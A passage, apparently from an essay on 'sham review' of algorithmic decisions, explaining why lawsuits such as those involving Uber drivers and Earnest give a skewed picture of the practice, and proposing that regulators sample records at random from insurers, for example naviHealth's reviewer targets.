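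Many people never learn that they have grounds to sue, so the cases can include only a small fraction of the people harmed by sham review, even if they exaggerate the share of organisations that practise it.

The parties also bias the record by choosing what to reveal. Plaintiffs quote the most damaging documents, while the company relies on statements from its own managers. A settlement usually ends the case before a judge has compared the two accounts, as happened with Earnest. Even when a judge does rule, the outcome may depend on which side had the burden of proof. Uber might have successfully defended all four of its decisions if the drivers had been required to prove that nobody had properly reviewed those decisions.

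A regulator could avoid much of this selection by requesting the same kinds of records from organisations it picks at random. It might ask 50 insurers for their reviewers' targets, their instructions to reviewers about the software and the time allowed for each case. If only two insurers pressured reviewers to follow the software, naviHealth's reported target would look exceptional, but if 30 did, the regulator would have found a common problem without waiting for anyone to sue.
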